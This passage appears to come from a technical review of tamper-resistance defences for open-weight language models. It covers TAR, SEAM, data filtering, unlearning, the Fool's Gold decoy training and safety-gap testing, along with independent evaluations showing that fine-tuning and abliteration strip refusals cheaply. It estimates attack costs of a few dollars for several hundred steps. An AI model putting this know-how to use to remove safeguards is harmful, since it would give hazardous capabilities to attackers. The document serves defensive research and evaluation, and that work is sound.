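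Let θ stand for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The developer looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × [average of S(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks] + R(θ)

S measures how unsafe the attacked copy is. R is the model's prediction error on harmless text, plus the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and the starting model's. λ sets how much weight resistance gets relative to ordinary ability.

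Working out which way to move θ is the hard part, because an exact answer would require tracing the effect of every small change in the starting weights through 64 steps of training. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate the answer by finding a change that would make the attacked copy safer and applying it to the original. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 3.0 to 2.4. If raising that weight by 0.1 would make the attacked copy safer, the developer raises it in the original from 3.0 to 3.1.

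TAR comes in two versions. In the refusal version, S is high if the attacked copy is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals. The knowledge version is meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking from the model, and S is high if the copy can still predict text on those subjects confidently. The team first tried raising the copy's error on such text. The error jumped early in the simulated attack but was low in later steps, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. Training the copy to be as unsure as possible about every next word worked much better, and kept working through all 64 steps.

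The table shows how the knowledge version affected a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are from multiple-choice tests on which guessing gets 25%, and the last column gives the average score across 26 attacks.

| Model | Other subjects, before attack | Hazardous biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, λ = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

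Achieving most of the resistance lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.8 points. Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowered it by another 7.8 points and added only 4.7 points of resistance. Across biology, chemistry and hacking, the final models lost an average of 10.6 points on other subjects.

The refusal version gained less. Across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the ordinary Llama model answered an average of 72.5% of harmful requests, and the hardened one answered 63.9%. Hardening also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.1 to 6.3.

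People can still teach a hardened model unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and brought back little hazardous knowledge. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform badly if the training data overlap with the restricted subject. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on discharge letters discussing infections might have this problem.

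### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argued that earlier defences only make an attack longer, since each training step still takes the attacker closer to a harmful model. Their method, SEAM, links harmful learning to a loss of general ability. The developer minimises

L(θ) = L_unlearn(θ) + α × L_refuse(θ) + β × cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

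The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attack has to improve those predictions by more. The second term is the model's error on refusals, and without it the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. In the third term, g_harm is the gradient for harmful training data and g_ordinary is the gradient for harmless data. This term is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. α and β set the balance between the terms.

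For example, in a model with two weights, g_harm might be (4, 1) and g_ordinary (−4, −1). An attacker who subtracts one-tenth of g_harm from the weights changes them by (−0.4, −0.1). This cuts the error on harmful answers by about 1.7 but raises the error on everything else by the same amount, so training the model to be harmful also makes it less useful.

In the team's own tests on Llama 2 7B, hardening only slightly lowered the model's average ability on four benchmarks, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks left the model harmless. The strongest attack pushed its average ability below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. The team counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while ability stayed above 30%, and no attack in their main comparison did both. In another test, the attacks used harmful data from subjects that the hardening had not covered. The mildest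 attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and ability at 49.7%, which narrowly meets the team's definition of a successful attack.

The gradient term roughly tripled the training time, though a developer needs to do this training only once per model. Wang and colleagues did not test SEAM on very large models. They also leave open whether an attacker could teach the model one harmful task while protecting its other abilities, which is what a competent attacker would probably try.

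### What outside testers found

Claims of durability have held up poorly in independent tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the knowledge version of TAR, which its developers reported had withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They repeated three of the original attacks on the published biology model, running each five times with different random seeds. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third worked only in part. In the new runs, all three raised the model's score on hazardous biology above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but came from runs that had gone well for the defence.

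The same thing happened with RepNoise, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful requests. The original tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the three attack strengths they tried, the most effective of five attack runs did about as much damage as an attack on an unprotected model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely undid the defence. They conclude that methods like these may hide harmful information without removing it.

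Small changes to the training settings made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Hardening the model also had side effects that the original evaluation had missed. The model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and lost ability on a wider range of tasks. It even answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model refused.

Part of the trouble was how the first results were reported. The headline figure for TAR was an average across 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on the same data. The average hid one attack that had already largely broken the safeguard, and the worst case matters more to a developer than the average.

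Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software fault explained some of the discrepancy. Their test attacks had presented the data only in orders already used in the model's training against simulated attacks. After they fixed the fault, the model consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied between runs. They now claim resistance for hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

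TAR seems to be typical. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best result under outside testing is several hundred training steps. Some of that gap may come from the different units, since 300 steps is already 9,600 examples if each step uses 32. For TAR, however, both figures are in steps, so the drop from 5,000 to about 500 is real. The methods that lasted longest also tended to seriously damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

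Kuo, Smith and Yadav independently tested SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). They hardened an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods, then fine-tuned each version on harmful data. The attack success rate was 76.6% with no hardening, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. They trained SEAM on different data than its inventors used, which may have weakened it. They also didn't report how much general ability the attacked SEAM model had left, but a collapsed model would be unlikely to produce so many answers that a judge considered harmful.

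Kuo and colleagues also found that edits made without any training defeat some hardened models. Their own defence, ART, simulates such an edit during hardening, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART cut the success rate of these edits from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate from 83% to 67% for edits and from 50.4% to 43.0% for fine-tuning, which is a useful gain, but both attacks still often work. On a smaller Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of edits from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from zero.

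### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, using their TamperBench toolkit. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that other teams had published. They used nine types of attack. Six were kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two were kinds of harmless fine-tuning meant to represent accidents, and one changed a model's internal activity while it ran.

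They tried 40 versions of each attack on each model, for 7,560 trials in total. From each set, they kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score that stayed within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro performance. When they dropped the limit and selected for harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, so it made little difference which one an attacker chose.

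TAR's model did best of the five hardened models, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model's. But before any attack it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Part of this gap arose because the model failed to give its answer as a letter in 22% of cases. A more forgiving judge raised its score to 0.24, still little more than half the ordinary model's. Because StrongREJECT scores vague or unconvincing answers lower, some of TAR's apparent safety may be due to this loss of ability.

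The table shows these results for TAR and SEAM alongside the others. All four rows are for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. MMLU is an easier version of MMLU-Pro.

| Tester | Method | Result after attack, unhardened | Result after attack, hardened | Ability lost in hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | TAR | 72.5% success | 63.9% success | MT-Bench 8.1 to 6.3 |
| Kuo and colleagues | TAR | 76.6% success | 50.4% success | MMLU 68.0% to 47.4% |
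| Kuo and colleagues | SEAM | 76.6% success | 73.4% success | MMLU 68.0% to 63.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | TAR | 0.88 StrongREJECT | 0.76 StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro 0.45 to 0.18 |

The tests differ too much for exact comparison, but the only large gain in resistance came with a large loss of ability.

Hossain and colleagues also made limited checks on larger, unhardened models, with 30 trials for each attack. Size gave no protection in these tests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families under the same type of attack. Under a second type of attack, the larger Qwen model reached 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89.

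The team then applied each of seven hardening methods to three models themselves, in case the published hardened models were unusually weak. Most methods made little difference. On the Llama 3 chat model, TAR lowered the average score under harmful attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, and it had no effect on the other two models. Two methods cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet the models still answered most harmful requests.

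Hardening did help against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the defences for this attack, a method called Booster cut the attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 base model. A version of TAR cut the score on the Llama 3 chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. The full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every one of these tuned defences.

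An attacker with the weights has no reason to use the weak version. But the weak version resembles what can happen when an honest user's training data contain a little harmful material, or when a fine-tuning service's filters let some through. Hardening looks more promising in those cases than against a determined attacker.

### Repairing a hardened model

TAR probably makes safeguards harder to remove but no harder to restore. That would count against assuming that safeguards that are easy to restore are also easy to remove. A TAR model can still learn economics, so it should also be able to relearn refusals, which its hardening training favoured. This is only an inference, because TamperBench and the tests by Kuo and colleagues measured only removal.

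SEAM could make safeguards harder both to remove and to restore. Wang and colleagues report that a model that has self-destructed is extremely hard to restore, which is as bad for a hospital that triggers the collapse by accident as it is for an attacker. The hospital could avoid having to repair the model by starting again from the original with cleaner data. An attacker can also start again, but will face the same defence.

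### What several hundred steps cost

The price of several hundred training steps depends on the size of the model, the amount of text in each step and the rent for a chip. A fair estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model needs four assumptions:

- Each step processes 16,000 tokens, or about 32 examples of 500 tokens.
- Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a common rule of thumb.
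- One data-centre chip manages 100 trillion useful operations a second, well below its advertised maximum.
- The chip costs $2 an hour, as in Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3.

Five hundred steps then process 8 million tokens and take about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. On one chip, this would take 64 minutes and cost $2.13. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. Its first row uses the earlier experiment in which six steps left a small Llama chat model answering 87.9% of harmful requests.

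| Case | Steps | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 6 | 0.01 | $0.03 |
| Hardened model, as outside testers found | 500 | 1.1 | $2 |
| Hardened model, as TAR's developers first claimed | 5,000 | 11 | $21 |
| Forty attempts of 500 steps each | 20,000 | 43 | $85 |

Hardening has raised the price of an attack about eightyfold, which is a real technical achievement, but the price is still very low. Even if TAR had worked as originally claimed, an attack would have cost about $21. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard on a model of this size would have to survive more than 2 million steps for the computation alone to cost $10,000.

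Larger models cost more to attack, roughly in proportion to their size, so 500 steps on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $19. Attackers also pay for failed runs. An attack that works one time in five would take five runs on average, or about $11 for the smaller model.

The developer's computing bill is also modest. The knowledge version of TAR took 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps, or 48,000 steps in total, which would cost about $205 on the same assumptions, plus the work of measuring each copy. The serious drawback is the lost ability, because it affects everyone who uses the model.

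These prices would stop someone who tries a ready-made attack once and gives up when it fails, and they might stop a few people who cannot rent a chip. They would not stop a hobbyist who knows how to fine-tune a model, let alone a criminal group or a professional team. They also would not stop anyone who wants to publish a copy without safeguards for others to download.

Training data could cost an attacker more than computing power. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable data is a real obstacle. It is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals, since a few dozen examples are often enough. It may be one if the developer filtered the model's original training data, because the attacker must then find data that teaches the missing knowledge as well as data that removes refusals.

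Qi and colleagues compare hardening to the rating of safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They suggest that developers make similarly limited claims about their models. A short delay is less useful for a model than for a safe, however. An alarm may bring someone to the safe within 15 minutes, but nobody will interrupt an attacker who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

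## Defences that change what the model knows or says

A developer can assume that someone will remove a model's refusals, and try to make the model less useful to an attacker once they are gone. Hardening methods such as TAR and SEAM are instead meant to stop the attacker from changing the model. A model that never learned a hazardous subject can't help much with it, even without refusals. Confident but unreliable answers may not help much either, if the attacker can't tell which ones are wrong.

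### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training that is meant to make a finished model forget something. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should have a strict meaning. Let D be the training data and F the part to be forgotten. An unlearned model should then satisfy

distance(unlearned model, model trained from scratch on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Training is partly random, so the distance compares the range of models that each procedure could produce.

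Most methods called "unlearning" make certain answers less likely, scramble the model's internal activity on a subject, or train the model to say that it doesn't know, rather than aiming to remove the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can fail every question about a subject while the knowledge is still in its weights.

Retraining experiments suggest that knowledge usually remains in a model after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. The examples were unrelated to the forgotten subject, so they could not have retaught it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which researchers retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others. The models recovered more than 88% of what they had supposedly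 lost.

Better unlearning methods withstand more retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) scored how well a model's unlearning of hazardous biology survived retraining. With a standard method, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes through the retraining data, and to 0.37 with 60 retraining examples. A hardened version scored 0.64 with 60 examples. But this attack was small compared with the hundreds of steps that outside testers have used against TAR.

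### Leaving the knowledge out

With data filtering, the developer trains the model without F from the start, which produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

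Their filter had two steps. Software first searched every document for 6,178 specialist terms and passed the about 92% that contained fewer than two. A small AI classifier then read the rest and discarded those it rated as hazardous. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. The "weak" filter did the same in that stage but used the classifier in a shorter final stage.

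Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Filtering took a larger share of GPU time, which is what developers pay for when they rent hardware. It used 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took 15,632. However, a developer can reuse the filtered data for other models.

The table shows the results before any attack. Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. In the second test, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to pick the right one by elimination.

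| Model | General ability, average of four tests | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 55.5% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 57.9% | 34.0% | 26.8% |

Filtering did no clear harm to general ability, unlike the most effective hardening methods. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher on the same multiple-choice questions, at 64.6%, so a filter would have to keep more biology knowledge out of a stronger model.

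O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore any of the hazardous knowledge. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model can therefore remove its refusals by accident, but can't accidentally restore facts that the model never learned.

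Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions and, with each one, gave the models a passage containing the answer. Filtered models then did well, much like unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a hazardous subject, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

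This weakness matters more for models that can search the web. The team points out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. But the model might still explain a passage the person couldn't follow, so a model that lacks the knowledge can still give some help, though less.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

The computing cost of the 10,000-step attack follows from the same rule of thumb as the earlier estimates for hardened models:

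C = 6ND = 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Converting C to GPU-hours requires knowing or assuming the chip's speed. O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion operations a second when they trained their models, while the earlier estimates used a more conservative 100 trillion.

A third figure is based on how long the attacks took, which O'Brien and colleagues report as about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the total for four runs and estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 GPU-hours. They calculate a cost of $50 at a rental price of $5 per GPU-hour. The table uses $2 per GPU-hour to match the earlier estimates.

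| Basis for the estimate | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 558 trillion operations a second | 6.3 | $13 |
| Reported running time | About 10 | $20 |
| 100 trillion operations a second | 35 | $70 |

On the most cautious assumption, the attack costs $70, about 33 times as much as 500 steps against a hardened model of similar size. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens would cost about $710. Computing power is therefore not a serious barrier at these sizes. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

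They think suitable data could be the main bottleneck. Their attack used a collection that other researchers had already assembled for more than $200,000, which also covered the test questions. An attacker starting from nothing might need tens of thousands of dollars and much expert help. At $20,000, the data would cost nearly 300 times as much as the computing.

This is plausible, but no one in the experiment had to collect the data, so it measured only the cheap part of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the link between the effort put into a dataset and the damage it does is poorly understood, so a rough collection might be good enough.

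The barrier would be highest for novices. Someone who can judge whether the training material is correct already has much of the knowledge that the model would supply. But once an expert has published the retrained model, a novice can download it, as with models whose refusals have been removed.

### Tests of filtering since Deep Ignorance

Later studies have found that filtering has more effect on larger models, but their findings differ on how hard it is to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents,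 the equivalent figure was about one 30th.

They also retrained the models until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model filtered by word took 13 times as many tokens to retrain as a model that had gone through unlearning, while the model filtered by document took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though they measured answers to test questions and used a larger model.

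Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took an attacker over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the $70 attack would cost over $1,400.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which scientists use to predict how proteins behave. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but left it about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance, which for the largest model took 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79 at the team's price of $4 per GPU-hour. The team concludes that filtering is moderately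 effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. The result supports the idea that data is the barrier, because undoing the defence was cheap once the data was available.

All three teams used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, so any estimate of the effect on models near the frontier is still an extrapolation.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the original result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the amount of information in a model doesn't determine how fast it can learn. Some changes to the weights leave every answer the same but alter the effect of later training. The team made changes of this kind, which took little compute, to two of the Deep Ignorance models, then trained both models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps.

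| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, which goes a little beyond their evidence. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. They also ran each test only three times, and for far fewer than 10,000 steps. But an attacker can make the same cheap change, so a developer shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

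Developers have adopted filtering unevenly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge and preserved its useful abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models, calls removing dangerous knowledge through data curation "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

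### Fool's Gold: wrong answers after an attack

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training their models on false biology, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a more successful defence that uses falsehood differently. The released model refuses hazardous requests as usual. If someone removes its refusals by abliteration, it gives fluent answers, many of which contain a serious error.

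The developer trains this behaviour by simulating the attack. The first stage of training minimises

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 × L_drift

L_decoy is the model's error on a set of false answers, with a simulated abliteration switched on. L_refuse is its error on its original refusals, with the simulation off. L_drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on harmless requests. In the second stage, the developer samples answers from the attacked model, has another AI model judge them, and trains the attacked model to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

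Simulating an attack during training can tie a model's behaviour to the state that a real attack creates. Russinovich showed this in a harmless experiment, training one model to produce a marker phrase while the simulated attack was on and another to produce it under normal conditions. The first model gave the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. The second gave it in 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

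Russinovich applied the full method to eight models. A model passed if at least 40% of its answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw after an attack, and if the released model kept its refusals and ordinary abilities. An answer has a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Seven models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers. The table includes the model that failed.

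| Model | Flawed answers after attack, undefended | Flawed answers after attack, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 14% | 20% |

An attacker might not notice the defence's effect. On 50 requests from the StrongREJECT test, the attacked Qwen3-14B model scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. But 91% of its answers were fatally flawed with the defence, compared with 32% without. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is true, so a developer who relied on it would think this defence had failed.

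The defence also survived some other attacks on Qwen3-14B. Reward-based training, the kind Microsoft used in its one-prompt attack, removed the refusals but left 36% to 65% of answers fatally flawed, because it rewarded compliance and not accuracy. Fine-tuning on harmless laboratory data cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers became vaguer rather than more accurate.

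The figures for single answers overstate the protection against an attacker who samples repeatedly. Sampling 64 answers to each request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on Gemma 4 31B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. Russinovich calls the Qwen3.5-27B result an important failure. These percentages are rough, since they come from 24 requests per model.

The main claim for Fool's Gold does not cover attackers who have their own source of correct information. In one test, training on information from outside the model cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defence also does nothing against users who get past the refusals with clever wording, without changing the weights. If an undefended copy of the model is public, attackers can use that instead, so Fool's Gold can protect only new models, not the many that developers have already released.

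The size of the effect is uncertain too, because an AI judge classified the answers as flawed or not. An expert who checked a sample of its verdicts confirmed 86% of the flaws, but also found serious errors in many answers the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Adjusting for this roughly halved the improvement that Russinovich could attribute to the defence.

False answers can also do harm. A review found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were potentially more hazardous than a correct answer would have been, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs of undefended models. The 10a Labs survey suggests that many people use stripped models for ordinary reasons, and after an attack the defended models answered harmless questions about laboratory procedures correctly less often, by 3 percentage points on average and 10 for GPT-OSS-20B. Russinovich has not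 released the defended models, and says a release would need a warning for people who use altered copies.

### Whether cheap repair still implies cheap misuse

Neither filtering nor Fool's Gold makes refusals hard to remove, or seems to make them hard to restore. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model whose training data had medical words removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Fool's Gold leaves refusals almost unchanged, so restoring them should be about as easy as in other models, but Russinovich did not test this.

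What changes is the cost of using the model once its refusals are gone. Let *h* be the cost of getting reliable hazardous answers from a model that no longer refuses. An attacker who wants those answers has to pay

removal cost *a* + cost of reliable answers *h*

In an ordinary model that knows the subject, *h* is close to zero, so if easy repair implies easy removal, it also implies easy misuse. Filtering raises *h* by the price of the missing data and a little computing, and Fool's Gold raises it by the effort of checking answers. The repair cost *r* doesn't reflect either increase. A hospital could restore a filtered model's refusals in a minute, but that wouldn't show that an attacker could easily make the model dangerous. With these defences, easy repair no longer implies easy misuse, though it probably still implies that refusals are easy to remove.

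The distinction matters most for biology and chemistry, where hazardous procedures depend on precise facts and finding an error can take money, materials and time. The evidence is still indirect, because the filtering studies tested related knowledge with multiple-choice questions or used medicine as a substitute, and nobody measured whether the models would help someone cause real harm.

Cyberattacks are harder to prevent this way, because a developer can't remove everything useful to a hacker without also removing much of what makes a model good at programming and at fixing security flaws. False answers should work less well too, because an attacker can often run code in private and see at once whether it works. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports an unlearning method that noticeably lowered a model's score on a cybersecurity test after retraining. But that test measures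 knowledge, and an agent that can run code and read error messages can make up for some missing knowledge by trial and error.

For general misuse, such as harassment or hateful propaganda, there is little specialist knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another team, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for a tendency to behave badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Fool's Gold had no effect on responses to requests for persuasive writing, which contains no procedure to falsify. For these harms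 *h* stays near zero, so the attacker's only real cost is removing the refusals.

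## Testing a model as an attacker would before release

Attackers can remove a model's refusals for between a few cents and a few thousand dollars, and no hardening method has raised that cost enough to stop a determined attacker. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model with its refusals removed, because that is the version an attacker will use. Testing it with refusals intact still helps predict how it will respond to ordinary users and the customers of hosting companies.

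Testing a model as released and testing a copy trained to comply with harmful requests can produce opposite results. Before OpenAI published GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, it tested the model on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The model refused to answer and scored about zero. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply, and to be better at biology, scored higher than human experts, who scored roughly 20%.

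Other developers seem to have relied on the first kind of test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence that Meta or Alibaba had tried to break their models' safeguards when testing them for release, and found that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Dangerous capability here means the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic weapons questions with answers that experts had checked. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research group FAR.AI, know of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use an estimate instead:

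dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of harmful requests answered

The accuracy figure comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Most of the questions are harmless, and the team scores the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so refusals don't affect the result. The other figure is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests that the model answers. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an accuracy of 0.85 in biology and answered 3% of harmful biology requests, and multiplying the two gives 0.03. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, it answered 80% with the same accuracy, which gives 0.68 and a safety gap of 0.65.

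The table applies this calculation to the team's published biology scores. The gaps are for fine-tuning and use unrounded figures.

| Model | As released | Fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples | Abliterated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
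| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | – | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The gap grows with model size in both families, though not at every step. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, it also rose from 0.21 to 0.59 in chemistry and from 0.20 to 0.51 in hacking. A developer who tested only the released versions would have found the 405-billion-parameter Llama model about as safe as the 1-billion-parameter one.

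The gap shows how far an ordinary safety test understates the danger, but a release decision should depend on the stripped model's own score. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous model, because the gap also depends on how often the model refused before the attack. A model that never refused would have no gap. The smallest Qwen model answered 74% of harmful biology requests as released, so it had almost no safeguards to remove, and fine-tuning only made it worse at answering. Between the Qwen models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the gap grew by 0.59, and more than half of that growth came from the larger model refusing more before the attack.

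That score is also rough, because a model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would still score 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also studied only two model families and could not produce a good abliterated version of the largest Llama model. Since abliteration beat fine-tuning on every smaller Llama model, 0.68 probably understates what an attacker could get from the largest.

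### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI went further than removing refusals. In this test, called malicious fine-tuning, the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as an attacker could. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

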